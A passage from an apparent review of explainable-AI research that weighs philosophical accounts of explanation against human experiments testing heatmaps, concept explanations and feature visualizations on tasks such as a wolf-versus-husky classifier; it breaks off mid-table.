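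Philosophers call the alternatives that did not happen *foils*. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it came in India rather than in other countries. Lipton proposes that a cause explains a contrast if it made the difference, which usually means that the foil had nothing corresponding to it. If the classifier correctly labels another husky on grass, snow explains why it treated the two pictures differently, but pointed ears do not, because both dogs have them.

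*Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which adapts Lipton's condition to AI, distinguishes this comparison of two actual cases from the question of why the model did not give a different answer for the same picture. Lipton thinks the second kind of contrast is often the one people care about. Ideally, people would compare a case with itself in a world where the effect did not occur. Nobody can observe that world, so they use a similar case instead. But as Lipton acknowledges, two real cases seldom differ in only one relevant way. The picture on grass may also have darker light, for example. With a classifier, researchers can get much closer to the ideal by editing the snow out of the picture and running the same model again.

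The philosopher David Lewis also defines explanation in terms of causes. In his account, explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. By that standard, the snow in the husky picture, the classifier's weights and the decision to use training photographs with snow are all explanations. A common test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it, and some evidence suggests that people reason this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which participants judged whether a ball had gone through a gate or missed it because another ball hit it. Their eyes followed the path the ball would have taken without the collision.

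The causal account rules out some statements that would help people predict a model's output. For example, screen doors may help someone predict the output "bathroom" even if they play no part in the network's answer.

### Miller's three properties

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications, mainly to bring this research to people who build explainable AI. Miller argues that most of these builders relied on their own intuition about good explanations, and that experts on a model are poorly placed to judge what helps a layperson. According to the literature Miller reviews, people's explanations are *contrastive*, since they answer "why this rather than that?". They are *selected*, since people give one or two causes out of many, with some bias in the choice. They are also *social*, since the explainer fits them to what the other person seems to believe. Miller also concludes that citing causes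 works better than citing probabilities, and that a statistical generalisation is unsatisfying unless something explains the generalisation itself.

A plain heatmap for "wolf" usually names no foil. The bright snow might be what separates "wolf" from "husky", or it might raise both scores. A list of concept scores for "wolf" has the same gap, but the weights of a concept bottleneck model can fill it. In the invented model from the previous section, subtracting the formula for "husky" from the one for "wolf" gives

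wolf − husky = 2 × snow − 6 × collar

With snow at 0.9 and the half-hidden collar at 0.1, the difference is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 in favour of "wolf". Pointed ears contributed 1.0 to the "wolf" score, more than anything except snow, but they cancel out of the difference because they contributed equally to "husky". A reader who saw only the contributions to "wolf" would think the ears helped decide between the two. Developers could make heatmaps contrastive in the same way, by computing them for the difference between two class scores.

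With a heatmap, viewers have to decide for themselves which bright areas matter. A concept list is easy to shorten to its top two or three entries, but ranking concepts by the size of their contribution differs from how people select causes. Cheng and Novick (1991) describe a proposal by the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré that people tend to pick the abnormal condition, such as a faulty component. This would explain why people normally blame a fire on the spark and not the oxygen. If fur contributed slightly more than snow to a "wolf" answer, a ranked list would put fur first, but a person would probably mention the snow, because a wolf detector is not supposed to depend on it. Ontology-linked explanations may have an advantage, since the ontology can record that snow belongs to the background.

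None of the formats is social by itself. A heatmap relies on what the viewer already knows, and Longo and colleagues point out that this works much better for some data than for others. If a heatmap shows that a classifier of horse pictures responds to a copyright watermark, viewers understand the problem immediately, but a heatmap over a biological sequence can be much harder to interpret. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) suggests that ontologies can help designers adjust an explanation to its audience by making it more general or more specific. For instance, software could replace "snow" with "ground cover", but it would still need information about which term a given reader needs.

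Miller's example of a good explanation is an imaginary dialogue with a program that classifies insects and spiders. The user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When the user asks how it knows, it highlights the legs in the picture. A heatmap works well at that point because it answers a question the user has just asked about location. Whether an explanation is social seems to depend more on the interface around it than on its format.

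A short concept list that compares two classes meets Miller's criteria better than a plain heatmap does. But these criteria mostly concern form, so the false explanation about pointed ears could meet them too.

### Simple explanations and the feeling of understanding

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. In the first experiment, 48 students read about a sick alien with two symptoms. In one version, one disease caused both symptoms, two other diseases caused one symptom each, and the students weren't told how common any of them were. When Lombrozo asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% chose the single disease. Other students read about two diseases that each caused both symptoms, one present in about 50 of the planet's 750 aliens and the other in about 73. Of these students, 92% chose the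 more common disease.

Of the students who chose the single disease, only 17% mentioned simplicity, while 39% wrote that one disease was enough to account for the symptoms and another 39% wrote that it was more likely. The last group may have been right. If the three diseases are independent and each affects 10% of aliens, the chance of having the single disease is 10% and the chance of having both of the others is 1%.

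A preference for simplicity is a mistake only when the simpler explanation is less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the 750 aliens have the single disease and 150 have each of the others. The single disease then has a probability of 1.3%, against 20% × 20% = 4% for the pair, so the pair is three times as likely. In her second and third experiments, Lombrozo set simplicity against probability and found that people needed disproportionate evidence to prefer the complex explanation. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how common its cause was. In the fourth experiment, people could overcome the preference when the probabilities unambiguously favoured the complex explanation.

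Later work suggests that the preference depends on the problem. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults strongly preferred one cause over two when explaining two independent effects, but only modestly when the two causes jointly produced a single effect. A third causal structure reversed the preference. The count of causes is also not fully objective. According to *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, earlier studies counted every cause that an explanation states to be present. For a classifier, this number depends on the vocabulary, because "snow" is one concept but "white, flat, at the bottom" is three.

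If these results carry over to models, many people will prefer the explanation "snow" to "snow, pale light and no collar", even when the model uses all three. They may then overestimate how often snow causes a "wolf" answer.

People can also think they understand a mechanism in more detail than they do, an error that the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002 as the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* outlines their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain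 the items. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the effect for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. This makes it less likely that ratings fall only because people discover specific gaps in their knowledge of a zipper. Trying to explain anything may make them more modest in general.

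*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one cause of the illusion is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A person who has used the wolf classifier for a month knows how to get a label from it and might mistake this for knowing how it produces that label. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives another possible cause, that people feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about. Researchers have also studied illusions of understanding in people who read explanations of AI models.

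Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, but adds that scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) makes a similar suggestion and distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding. Hempel and Oppenheim had already warned against relying on that sense. However convincing an explanation feels, it is worth little if it could explain the opposite outcome equally well. For example, they write that when people hear a town has been heavily bombed, it seems natural that morale collapsed, but it would seem just as natural that the inhabitants became defiant.

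A reader's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that it is true, and weaker evidence that it is complete. Asking people whether they understand a model will not show whether they do.

### Whether understanding requires truth

No readable explanation of a large network is complete. Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete too, so incompleteness alone cannot disqualify an explanation. Falsehood is a harder problem, because simplifying often means saying something not quite true. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can understand something through a false explanation.

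Hempel and Oppenheim require the premises of an explanation to be true. They reject the weaker condition that the evidence should strongly support the premises, because an account could then be a correct explanation one year and stop being one the next, as the evidence changed. They would rather say that it was never correct. Under this rule, "the classifier outputs 'wolf' whenever there is snow" explains nothing if the network responds to pale ground and makes some exceptions. The developers would need a true claim, such as "the pale ground raised the 'wolf' score in this picture".

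Other philosophers think that understanding does not require truth. Van Fraassen comes close to this position. He holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, which roughly means that it fits everything observable. He thinks simplicity and explanatory power are reasons to use a theory but do not make it more likely to be true. He does rule out explanations that contradict accepted knowledge. For a classifier, his view suggests that a simplified explanation is good enough if it gets the outputs right, even if the computation inside is quite different. But this depends on what counts as observable. Researchers can record a network's activations and edit its features, so an explanation that fits every output may still conflict with what they observe inside.

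A third position allows some false parts, provided that they do not affect what the person is trying to understand. Scientific explanations are often like this. Van Fraassen notes that physiologists leave out relativistic corrections and treat nearly all processes as deterministic. Even Hempel and Oppenheim say that Kepler's laws can explain a planet's position, although general relativity slightly modifies those laws and their own fourth condition, applied strictly, would rule the explanation out.

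This third position seems the most workable for models, but it makes the quality of an explanation depend on its use. "It responds to snow" is a harmless simplification for a biologist whose cameras are all in northern forests, but it would mislead someone with cameras on a white beach. A developer who simplifies an explanation should therefore state the range of inputs for which it holds.

### Everyday explanation as a standard for audits

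Miller deliberately concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, and a model auditor could object that this is the wrong standard. An auditor looks for faults that nobody expected. People's explanations leave out most causes, favour simple stories and adapt to what the listener already believes, any of which could hide such a fault. Cheng and Novick recount that the philosopher John Stuart Mill called the everyday choice of a cause "capricious".

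Hart and Honoré replied to Mill that people choose one cause among many conditions in a sensible and systematic way. If people pick out the abnormal condition, an everyday explanation of the husky error would mention the snow, which is what the auditor needs to hear. The auditor has to select something, because nobody can read millions of weights. A contrastive question can also be demanding. Asking why the model answered "wolf" for this husky but not for that one points more directly to the fault than a complete record of the network's activity would.

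The reply is convincing about how to present an explanation, but less so about how to check one. What seems abnormal depends on the auditor's expectations, so a model that relied on something the auditor considered normal, such as fur length, could pass unquestioned. Auditors also need to know how a model behaves over many inputs, while everyday explanations usually concern one event, so Hempel and Oppenheim's demand for general laws that yield predictions is the better guide here. An auditor could reasonably use Miller's properties to decide what to read first, then apply Hempel and Oppenheim's stricter standard before believing it.

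### Criteria that experiments can test

Despite their disagreements, these theories lead to fairly concrete tests:

| Criterion | Test with the wolf classifier |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction | Readers predict the output for new pictures, including wolves on grass and huskies on sand. |
| Contrast | Researchers remove the named cause and check whether the answer changes from "wolf" to "husky". |
| Selection | Readers who see the top two concepts predict about as well as readers who see twenty. |
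| Fit to the audience | Biologists and programmers each get the explanation, and researchers compare their results. |
| Awareness of gaps | Readers rate their understanding before they make predictions, and researchers compare the ratings with the scores. |

Theory cannot settle which format will do best on these tests. Miller's properties favour contrastive concept lists, but a reader may learn more from twenty heatmaps than from twenty lists, or may learn nothing from either. None of these accounts specifies how to weigh the criteria against each other. For example, shortening a list from twenty concepts to two makes it easier to read but probably worse for prediction, to a degree that depends on the model and the reader.

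## Experiments in which people predict the model or find its faults

Prediction is probably the easiest of these criteria to test. In a forward simulation experiment, participants can study some of a model's answers together with explanations. If they then predict new answers better than people who studied the same answers without explanations, they learned something about the model from the explanations. In related experiments, researchers give people a model with a known fault and check whether they find it.

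### Why participants should not see explanations during the test

If a heatmap program coloured a picture red when the model's answer was "wolf" and blue when it was "husky", participants who saw the heatmaps during the test would soon predict every answer correctly without learning that the model relies on snow. Real explanations can also reveal the answer, though less obviously. If the bright area covers the ground in "wolf" pictures and the dog in "husky" pictures, people can learn which pattern goes with which answer without understanding why.

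In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) therefore showed explanations while participants were learning and hid them during the test. Participants could look back at the examples they had studied, so they did not have to rely on memory.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares explanation formats for tabular data, instead defines forward simulation to let participants use the explanation of the case they are predicting. This measures how well people can read an explanation, and someone could do well and still be unable to predict anything without the explanation.

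Another way to avoid the problem is to change the input. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. With the wolf classifier, they would see the snow heatmap and then predict the output for the same dog on grass. The explanation is for the original picture, so it cannot contain the new output. Both works call this counterfactual simulation, although in Doshi-Velez and Kim's version the participant chooses the change.

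The comparison group matters too. In the forward test of *Evaluating Explainable AI*, people studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Then they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Colin and colleagues object that people may do better the second time because of practice, so in their experiments each person saw only one kind of explanation, or none.

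### Utility-K, worked on the wolf classifier

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online to test six attribution methods on three tasks. After they removed uncooperative participants, about 240 people remained for each task, or roughly 30 for each of eight conditions. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method, one saw no explanation, and one saw a control map that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture without using the model.

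Each participant went through three sessions. In each one, they studied five pictures with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. The measure of success is

Utility-K = P( ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x) ) / P( ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x) )

Here f(x) is the model's answer for picture x, and ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied K pictures with explanations. ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied the same pictures without explanations. P is the proportion of test pictures for which the prediction matches the model's answer. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a participant who correctly predicts the model's mistake gets full credit.

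The first task used a classifier much like the one that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained on wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues had asked people whether they trusted their classifier, while this experiment measured whether people could predict it. The model was wrong about half of the pictures, so a participant who just recognised the animals would score about 50%. Grad-CAM had these results:

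| Session | Pictures studied (K) | Correct with Grad-CAM | Correct without explanations | Utility-K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

Over all three sessions, the Utility is (77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1) / (55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9) = 1.34. On average, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps for fifteen pictures predicted 82% of the model's answers, against 62% for people who had seen no heatmaps.

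In the second task, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The model often confused these two species, and it had misclassified half of the pictures in the experiment. The table gives the overall Utility for four of the six methods. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of a picture.

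| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the leaves, the six methods scored between 1.05 and 1.13, and three were significantly better than no explanation. On the foxes, none was better than no explanation.

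The ratios exaggerate the difference between the first two tasks because the score has a ceiling. People who saw no explanations already predicted 75% of the leaf answers, so perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.33, compared with 1.62 for the wolves. The difference is still considerable in percentage points, as the best method added about 21 for the wolves and 10 for the leaves.

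The ranking of the methods also changed, with the plain gradient map among the two least useful for the wolves but tied for the best on the leaves. Grad-CAM's coarse grid can show a patch of snow, but it may be too blurred to show the veins and edges of a leaf. A team that chose a heatmap method from the wolf results would therefore have chosen badly for the leaves.

Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task with this design at about $50, which weakens the usual excuse that experiments with people are too expensive.

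### Faithful heatmaps that did not help

Colin and colleagues tested whether unfaithful heatmaps could explain the failure on the foxes. They used a common automated metric called Deletion, in which a program removes the pixels that the heatmap marks as most important and measures how far the class score falls. Deletion scores did not predict usefulness. The heatmaps for the foxes were not noticeably less faithful than the others, and in the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores. With only six methods and three tasks, this is weak evidence that faithfulness makes heatmaps less useful, but it is a good reason not to choose a method by its Deletion score.

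They also tested whether the unhelpful heatmaps were too complex, using the size of the compressed image file as a rough measure of complexity. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the wolves, but complexity could not explain the results for the foxes either.

The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Highlighted snow in wolf pictures looks obviously different from highlighted grass in husky pictures. In the fox pictures, every method highlighted regions that looked alike in both species. If the ears are highlighted in both, the viewer learns that ears matter but not which ear shape indicates which species. Every heatmap has this limitation, because it shows where the important regions are but not what about them matters, and this apparently determined whether people learned anything. The three tasks differ in many other ways, though, so similarity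 may not be the only reason.

Comparing existing methods is also a poor way to isolate the effect of faithfulness, because their heatmaps differ in sharpness and complexity as well. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled faithfulness directly. Its 200 participants saw wavy curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve contained either an extra peak (class A) or an extra valley (class B) at a random position, hidden among natural bumps of about the same size. A heatmap marked the position and stayed visible during the test. It could not reveal the class, because it looked the same for peaks and valleys.

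For one group, the heatmap marked exactly the right stretch of the curve. For the others, the experimenters shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked stretch was right. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more:

| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

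Guessing would give 50%. Faithfulness clearly matters, since people learned almost nothing from the two least correct heatmaps. But the results were too uncertain to show whether 100% and 85% differed, and going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. If popular heatmap methods differ only slightly in faithfulness, it is not surprising that Colin and colleagues did not detect an effect on people.

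Even in the group with fully correct heatmaps, some participants stayed near 50% accuracy while others predicted very well, and Baer and colleagues could not say why. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their prediction accuracy only in this group, so people with poor explanations could not tell how little they had learned, as with the illusion of explanatory depth.

Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Forward simulation therefore cannot establish which rule a person has in mind. Someone who thinks the wolf classifier responds to cold weather will predict the same answers as someone who knows about the snow, unless the test includes a frosty scene without snow. The test pictures determine which misunderstandings an experiment can detect.

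### Why the mental task matters more than the heatmap method

The pattern in these three tasks also appears in a much larger set of experiments. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how heatmaps affect people's performance. Of these, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation:

- 55.3% of the 47 found a benefit.
- 29.8% found a cost, such as lower accuracy or slower work.
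- 70.2% found no effect.

The categories overlap because a study that found a benefit for one kind of picture and no effect for another counts in both. Müller warns against reading too much into the percentages, which also don't account for the size of each effect or the number of participants. Still, the percentages are enough to rule out a simple claim that heatmaps work or that they don't.

To explain the differences, Müller looked at what participants had to work out, because the instructions alone did not predict the results. For example, Colin and colleagues asked participants in all three of their experiments to predict the model's answer. But for the wolves they had to notice a bias, for the leaves they had to learn a successful strategy, and for the foxes they had to understand why the model confused two similar animals. Across the studies in the review, heatmaps helped with the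 first two kinds of problem and consistently failed with the third.

The attribution method had less influence than one might expect. About half of the studies reported that results depended on the explanation method, but Müller thinks this overstates its importance. Nearly 80% of the studies varied the method, sometimes by including formats other than heatmaps, so they had many chances to find a difference, while few varied the task. Several studies found no difference between attribution methods, and in others even deliberately distorted heatmaps had little effect. There were exceptions, including an experiment in which people could tell from Grad-CAM that a model relied on a flaw in its data but did no better than chance with another method. The conclusion about tasks also has a weakness, because it mostly comes from comparing separate studies that used different models, pictures and participants.

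Gains were most consistent when people looked for faults. A heatmap shows a location, which is enough for a person to find many faults. Snow, a watermark or a caption has its own place in the picture, and viewers already know that it should not affect the answer. With the foxes, the model uses a sensible part of the picture but handles the information there wrongly, so knowing the location does not help. Heatmaps rarely helped people classify pictures themselves, a task closer to making real decisions with a model's support.

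In two studies in Müller's review, participants who saw heatmaps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, but they did not reject it completely. Heatmaps helped them when the model had learned a misleading correlation, but not when the fault came from wrong training labels or from resetting some of the model's weights. In another study, professional AI developers tended to stop searching once they had found one apparent problem in a few pictures.

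Heatmaps did worse against other explanations than against no explanation. Of the 25 studies that compared ordinary heatmaps with extended heatmaps or other formats, 76% found that the ordinary ones did worse. The alternatives included several heatmaps per picture, similar examples from the training data, and heatmaps combined with concepts. The combination with concepts did better in every study that tested it. The 76% figure probably overstates the advantage of the newer formats somewhat, because about half of the publications in the review were papers about a new technique with an experiment added, and researchers who have invented an alternative to heatmaps usually hope that it does better.

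### Concepts in tests of prediction and fault finding

One of those alternatives allows a fairly direct comparison between heatmaps and concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, put concept explanations through the same three tasks with wolves, leaves and foxes. Their method cuts pictures into crops and records the network's activations for each crop in a table A. It then approximates this table by a product of two smaller ones without negative numbers:

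A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. To measure a concept's importance, the method varies these amounts at random and records how much of the variation in the model's output is due to that concept. People see the crops that contain the most of each concept and a map of where the concept appears in the picture. The concepts have no names, so people have to work out, for example, that a row of white crops means snow.

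On the wolves, CRAFT reached a Utility of 1.53, well above Grad-CAM's 1.34, and participants correctly predicted about 94% of the model's answers. When they saw only the crops, the score was 1.38, so most of the advantage over Grad-CAM came from showing the maps together with the crops. On the leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15, barely more than the best heatmap. On the foxes it scored 0.87, so concepts did not solve the problem on which heatmaps had failed. ACE, an older concept method, did worse than CRAFT on all three tasks, scoring 1.15, 1.05 and 0.78 respectively.

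Fel and colleagues were testing their own method, and several of them had also designed the test. They took the scores for heatmaps and for no explanation from the earlier experiment, so the groups they compared did not take part at the same time. Müller's review cites both papers as evidence that heatmaps help with wolves and leaves but not with foxes, although both report the same heatmap data.

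An experiment with a different task led to nearly the opposite conclusion about concepts. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) built a set of artificial pictures in which they controlled every fault. The pictures show two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, made of eight blocks. The animals differ in the position of their legs, but the researchers also made colour and block shape correlate with the class. A network trained on these pictures used all three attributes. The background and the animal's posture carried no information about the class.

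The 240 participants, all unfamiliar with these animals, had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. One group saw a grid of 50 pictures instead of a conventional explanation. Its five columns ranged from pictures the model classified as Peeky with very high certainty to those it classified as Stretchy with very high certainty. Another group saw concepts, shown as rows of example pictures with the matching regions highlighted.

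A third group saw counterfactuals, pictures gradually altered until the model's answer changes. The network in this experiment can run backwards, which makes these pictures easy to produce. It converts a picture into a list of numbers z and computes the score as w · z + b. Adding αw to z raises the score by α(w · w), and running the network backwards from the new list gives the altered picture.

After the researchers had excluded people who misunderstood the task, 192 remained. These are the percentages who judged each attribute correctly:

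| Attribute | Relevant to the model? | Picture grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People who only compared pictures with the model's answers did far better than people who saw concept explanations. The concept group did worse than chance, which means the explanations misled them. About 81% of that group thought the background mattered.

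Their written comments suggest how this happened. They expected the program to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, but in many pictures it highlighted the entire animal. Colour, shape and posture all occupy the same region, so the highlighting could have meant any of them. Sixt and colleagues had designed the pictures to create this difficulty and predicted the result before collecting the data. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the model's score (0.21 to 0.34). A concept method more closely connected to the model's output might have done better.

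Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the picture grid overall. They helped people identify the legs and the colour as relevant, but made them worse at ruling out the background, which changed very slightly as the animals changed. Some participants noticed these changes and concluded that the background was relevant. Their conclusion had some basis, since changing only the background reversed the model's answer in 2.6% of pictures, compared with 3.9% for block shape, but the background's effect had no consistent direction.

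The results for concepts may differ because a crop can isolate some faults but not others. A crop can show snow without the wolf, because the snow lies in its own part of the picture, but no crop can show an animal's colour without also showing its shape. Concept galleries may therefore work well for faults that can be cropped out and badly for faults that always appear together with something else. For the second kind, the results of Sixt and colleagues suggest starting with a sorted grid of the model's answers, which is also much simpler to produce.

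### Faults that appear only as repetition

A person who finds the right pattern also has to recognise that it is a fault. Müller and Klausing (2026) studied this in *When more precision is worse*, using pictures of people near railway tracks. An AI had supposedly decided whether each situation was dangerous. To explain the decision, the screen showed five other pictures that the AI treated as similar.

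If all five share a property with the original, the AI probably uses that property. If the property varies among them, the AI probably ignores it. The experimenters varied three properties that matter for danger (the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action) and one that did not, the background. In 128 trials, 59 participants rated how well the AI had done its job, on a scale from 0 to 100:

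| Property | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

For the first three, participants sensibly preferred an AI that used the property. For the background, they gave about equal ratings, slightly favouring an AI that used it. They should have preferred one that ignored it, because an AI that recognises danger by the scenery may fail at another railway line. Of the 59 participants, 40 were indifferent to the background, 14 preferred it to stay the same, and only 5 marked the AI down for this. When the pictures varied in distance, which matters most, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

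This seems to conflict with the good results for fault finding, but the earlier experiments mostly involved faults that a viewer could see in isolation. If the explanation for "wolf" is a row of plain white patches, the viewer sees only snow. If it is a row of whole photographs, each with a wolf standing in snow, the viewer has to compare them, notice that the snow repeats, and then decide that the repetition is bad. This is hard because the wolves attract attention and snow is an ordinary place to find them. Viewers in the railway experiment had the same difficulty with a person in a familiar scene.

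Real cases would probably be even harder. In the experiment, the same background reappeared, while a real model might rely on sunny weather or rural surroundings, which would look different in every picture. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other pictures, so ignorance of this principle was not an obvious cause of their difficulty.

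The result could mean that participants missed the repetition, or that they noticed it and thought it unimportant. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have judged whether the background matters for danger, which is an easier question than whether the AI was wrong to use it. Ratings cannot separate these possibilities. If the experimenters had asked participants to predict the AI's decision for the same person at a different railway line, they could have learned whether participants understood that the AI depended on the background. The AI was also simulated, and the participants were not railway or AI experts.

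### Newer comparisons of formats

Some recent experiments compare formats without measuring what people learn about a model. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 people used interactive heatmaps, concepts and prototypes (typical examples) in a bird identification task. The controls helped them find relevant information quickly but created new difficulties, so the paper recommends choosing default views carefully. The study is more useful for designing interfaces than for ranking the formats.

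Elisha and colleagues tested their method ConEx with 58 people, who saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts. The participants also judged whether each candidate was recognisable and described it in a word or two. Such a test can show that people recognise a concept and agree on what it is. But Sixt and colleagues had criticised matching tasks of this kind as too simple to measure any insight into the model. A participant could match every patch of snow correctly without learning that snow makes the classifier label a picture "wolf".

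*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) introduced the sketch as a new format. The system predicts named concepts, such as a raised eyebrow, locates each one in a photograph of a face, and draws a few lines to emphasise those places. In the main experiment, 176 people saw a sketch, a heatmap or another picture of a face for 33 to 167 milliseconds. They then chose one of six expressions and picked the facial movements they had seen.

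People did much better with sketches than with plain heatmaps, which were the least helpful format even with longer viewing. At 33 milliseconds, people matched the model's answer more often from a sketch than from the original photograph. But the heatmaps were shown without the face underneath, which made them hard to interpret. When the experimenters used the heatmap to reveal the important parts of the photograph, people did considerably better.

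The experiment also measures something different from forward simulation. Participants reported the expression that the picture conveyed, so an explanation succeeded if it gave the answer away, whereas Colin and colleagues hid their explanations to prevent that. A simple outline of the face also did better than the photograph at 33 milliseconds, although it contained no information about how the model had reached its answer. Sketches may therefore be a good way to communicate a prediction quickly, but the experiment did not test whether they help people find a model's errors.

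## Experiments in which people identify what an internal feature responds to

A concept explanation helps only if people understand its concepts correctly. When a feature has no name, they have to work out what it responds to from pictures that activate it. Several experiments have measured how well people do this.

### Choosing between two pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed a test that later researchers adopted. It used feature maps from GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. For each feature map, participants saw nine example pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to choose the one that activated the feature map strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the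 time.

With real photographs as examples, people correctly identified what a feature responds to 92% of the time. With synthetic images made by the method in *Feature Visualization*, they were right 82% of the time, took about 3.7 seconds longer and felt less confident. Without any examples, they did little better than chance. The researchers had meant the real photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic images to beat. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 people gave the same result. In the second experiment, people with experience of neural networks did no better than laypeople.

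Real pictures often cannot separate what activates a feature from what merely appears alongside it, but the test largely hides this weakness. Suppose a feature responds to grass, and most of the pictures that activate it strongly show dogs on grass. A participant who concludes that it responds to dogs will usually still choose correctly, because the new photograph also activates the feature strongly and so probably shows a dog on grass too.

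In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on 767 neurons and feature maps from nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. The networks' accuracy at classifying pictures ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people scored about 80% with real examples for all of them. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. For every network, real photographs again helped people more than synthetic images did.

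The 80% accuracy applies only to pictures that activate the feature very strongly or very weakly. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose new photographs with less extreme activations, accuracy fell sharply. Someone may be able to tell that a feature responds more strongly to a snowfield than to a kitchen without knowing whether it responds to a light frost.

### Correct answers by elimination

Participants can also do well without knowing what the feature responds to. Suppose the nine weak examples all show kitchens, and the two new photographs show a kitchen and a snowy forest. The forest is the obvious choice, whether the feature responds to snow, trees or daylight.

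*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), which shares researchers with the earlier wolf and fox experiments, measured how much this matters. The study took two of the networks that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested and replaced the strong examples with pictures from the middle of each feature's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These pictures give almost no information about the feature, so participants should have scored at chance, 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 46 people scored 53.6% with ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

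The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 had looked easier to interpret. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order:

| Network | Original score | Score with uninformative examples | Difference |
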